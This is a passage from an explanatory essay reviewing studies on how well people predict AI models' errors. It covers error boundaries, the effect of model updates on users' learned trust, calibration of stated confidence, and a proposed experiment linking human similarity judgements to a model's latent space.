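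The reversal is weaker evidence than it seems. At the 99% threshold, the score consists almost entirely of people's average doubt about wrong answers, which was about 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca. With 500 sampled question pairs, a gap this small could be due to chance. The formula also divides by the highest score possible for each model, which removes the advantage of making fewer mistakes. The result suggests that people's beliefs fit GPT-4's errors slightly less well than Alpaca's, but it does not suggest that people relying on GPT-4 would encounter more errors. The study also did not observe anyone choosing when to use a model.

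### Users and newer systems

All of those models are now obsolete, and recent user studies also used older or simulated systems, so they don't show how well people predict today's best models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation from the model and 63.4% with one, but their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5. Accuracy varied from 36% to 84% depending on the kind of follow-up question and whether people had an explanation.

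People also predict an AI's choices less accurately than they predict other people's. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found this in a laboratory experiment, and also found that participants expected the AI to choose as they would themselves.

Experience with one task can distort expectations about another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a scripted AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. People whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, people revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as the evidence warranted.

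Grouping tasks more carefully by subject may not make a model's success much easier to predict. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' performance varied widely even between prediction tasks based on the same dataset, and that subject expertise did not explain the variation. Models' ratings of their own skill at a task were also fairly unreliable.

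One recent experiment found little evidence that people penalize an AI tool more for errors on easy tasks than for errors on hard ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 to 24 to 21 cents as the number of errors rose. But errors on easy diagrams lowered bids by only about a cent more than errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

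Anthis and colleagues suggest distinguishing whether a tool's abilities match what users expect from how clearly users can see those abilities. A calculator is nothing like a person, but people know what it can do. In this experiment the tasks appeared in rough order of difficulty, followed by a summary of the results, so even the unexpected pattern was probably easy to see. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants had a much less obvious pattern to learn. If this explanation is right, people can still work well with a machine that fails in unfamiliar ways, provided that its failures follow a rule they can learn.

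### Errors that people can learn

Gagan Bansal and colleagues had already tested which rules people can learn in a 2019 study, *Beyond Accuracy* (not the 2025 study of AI advisers with the same main title). Online workers played a game in which a simulated adviser, Marvin, judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Accepting Marvin's advice earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could instead press a button that gave the correct answer but earned nothing. Accepting therefore made money on average only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The correct labels followed an arbitrary rule, so to earn money workers had to learn Marvin's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong.

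For one worker, Marvin failed on every small circle. The worker first learned to reject small red circles, then made mistakes on small blue ones, and only realised about halfway through the game that colour didn't matter. Across the experiment, people earned more when a single condition described the errors, such as "red and square", than when two did, such as "red and square, or small and circular". They did worse when objects had more features.

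The consistency of Marvin's errors also mattered. Workers still improved with practice when Marvin failed on only 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and no others. When it failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that didn't, the share of workers making the best choice stayed near 50%. The payments may partly explain this, because accepting advice about the safer objects then earned an average of only 1 cent, so workers had little reason to prefer it. Bansal and colleagues also left out the lowest-scoring quarter of workers, who may have found the rules hardest to learn.

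An update can make people's knowledge of an error boundary out of date. Suppose Marvin is right about 80 of 100 objects and fails on 20 small circles. A worker who knows this accepts the other 80 answers and earns $3.20. An update then fixes the errors on small circles but introduces errors on 10 large squares, so Marvin's accuracy rises to 90%. A worker who keeps the old rule still accepts 80 answers, but 10 are now wrong, so earnings fall to $1.20. Learning the new rule would raise them to $3.60.

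Bansal and colleagues found this kind of harm in a separate experiment on updates, which they also discuss in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). They measure an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new one still gets right, or 70 out of 80 in the example. They recommend training new versions to avoid errors in cases where users have learned to trust the old one. Users of a language model face the same risk whenever its developer replaces it.

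People who understand when an AI fails can work around its failures as well as reject its bad advice. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a combat game in which researchers rigged AI helpers to fail in specific situations. One helper stopped attacking if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this could lure enemies out of that corner. The paper suggests that a simpler, less capable AI may sometimes make a better teammate than a stronger but less predictable one.

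### What a model knows and what people think it knows

A model could also warn users about individual answers, so they wouldn't have to learn its error boundary. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) found that models have useful information about their own accuracy that their explanations don't convey. The study tested GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice exam questions and a version of GPT-4o on trivia. For the exam questions, a model's confidence was the probability it gave to its chosen answer. For trivia, it was the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its own answer was true. Participants saw only the question and the model's explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

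The researchers measured how often a right answer received more confidence than a wrong one. For the models' own confidence, this was 75% to 78% of the time. For people, it was 59% to 60%, where guessing would give 50%. They also measured calibration error by sorting answers into groups with similar confidence:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − accuracy|

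If people are 90% confident in a group of answers and 60% are right, the calibration error for that group is 0.3. People's calibration error was much larger than the models', mostly because people were overconfident. The choice of questions probably exaggerated their overconfidence, because the researchers sampled fairly evenly across levels of model confidence. This made hard questions more common than usual, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

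In a second experiment, longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest answers had 9. People given long explanations were more confident in a right answer than a wrong one 54% of the time, compared with 57% for the shortest answers. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may be partly responsible, since people tend to prefer detailed answers.

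Wording helped more. People were less confident when an answer began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". When the researchers kept only the trials in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the exam questions didn't improve, because most of them didn't know enough to replace an answer they doubted.

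Newer evidence suggests that models still need help to give such warnings. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models were overconfident about which tasks they could solve, and stayed overconfident while working through multi-step tasks. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) found that models put probabilities into words fairly consistently but with poor calibration. Giving them better statistics did not solve the problem, so the step that turns numbers into words needs its own correction.

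### Connecting behaviour to the latent space

None of these studies of users compared people's expectations with the latent space of the model they were judging. Their results are consistent with a mismatch between human and machine representations, but don't prove one. A model could group questions much as people do and still make a mistake when it turns its internal state into an answer, as some models did when comparing numbers in different notations. People could also predict poorly because they revise their beliefs too slowly or trust long explanations. And they can predict a machine well without sharing its representations, as they do with a calculator.

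Bansal and colleagues describe how a mismatch could make a machine's failures seem random, which happens when two cases look the same to a person but differ for the machine. Their game shows that seemingly random failures are hard to learn, but the researchers programmed the randomness themselves, so the game can't show how often a mismatch makes failures seem random in real systems.

An experiment that connects the two would need the same questions for people and for an open model:

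1. Record the model's internal state for each question and whether it answers correctly.
2. Ask people how similar the questions are, and have them predict the model's success on one question from its answer to another.
3. Check whether success on one question predicts success on its neighbours in the latent space better than on the questions people consider similar.
4. Test whether people's predictions are worst for pairs that the two groupings treat differently, after allowing for difficulty.

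A stronger version of the study would retrain the model to change its groupings without changing its accuracy, then test whether new participants are better at predicting what it will get right.

Parts of this experiment have been done separately. Vafa and colleagues' survey covers the human predictions. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes to read a model's internal state after it had processed a question but before it began to answer. The probes, trained on trivia, predicted whether the answer would be correct, and they also worked on other factual questions. They did better than the models' stated confidence but were less successful on questions that required mathematical reasoning. Neither study combines human predictions with readings of the model's internal state. Tucker and colleagues came closer with their digit classifiers,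 because they changed the latent space and measured whether people could foresee errors. However, their participants could see where each image landed on a map, and users of a language model have no such map.
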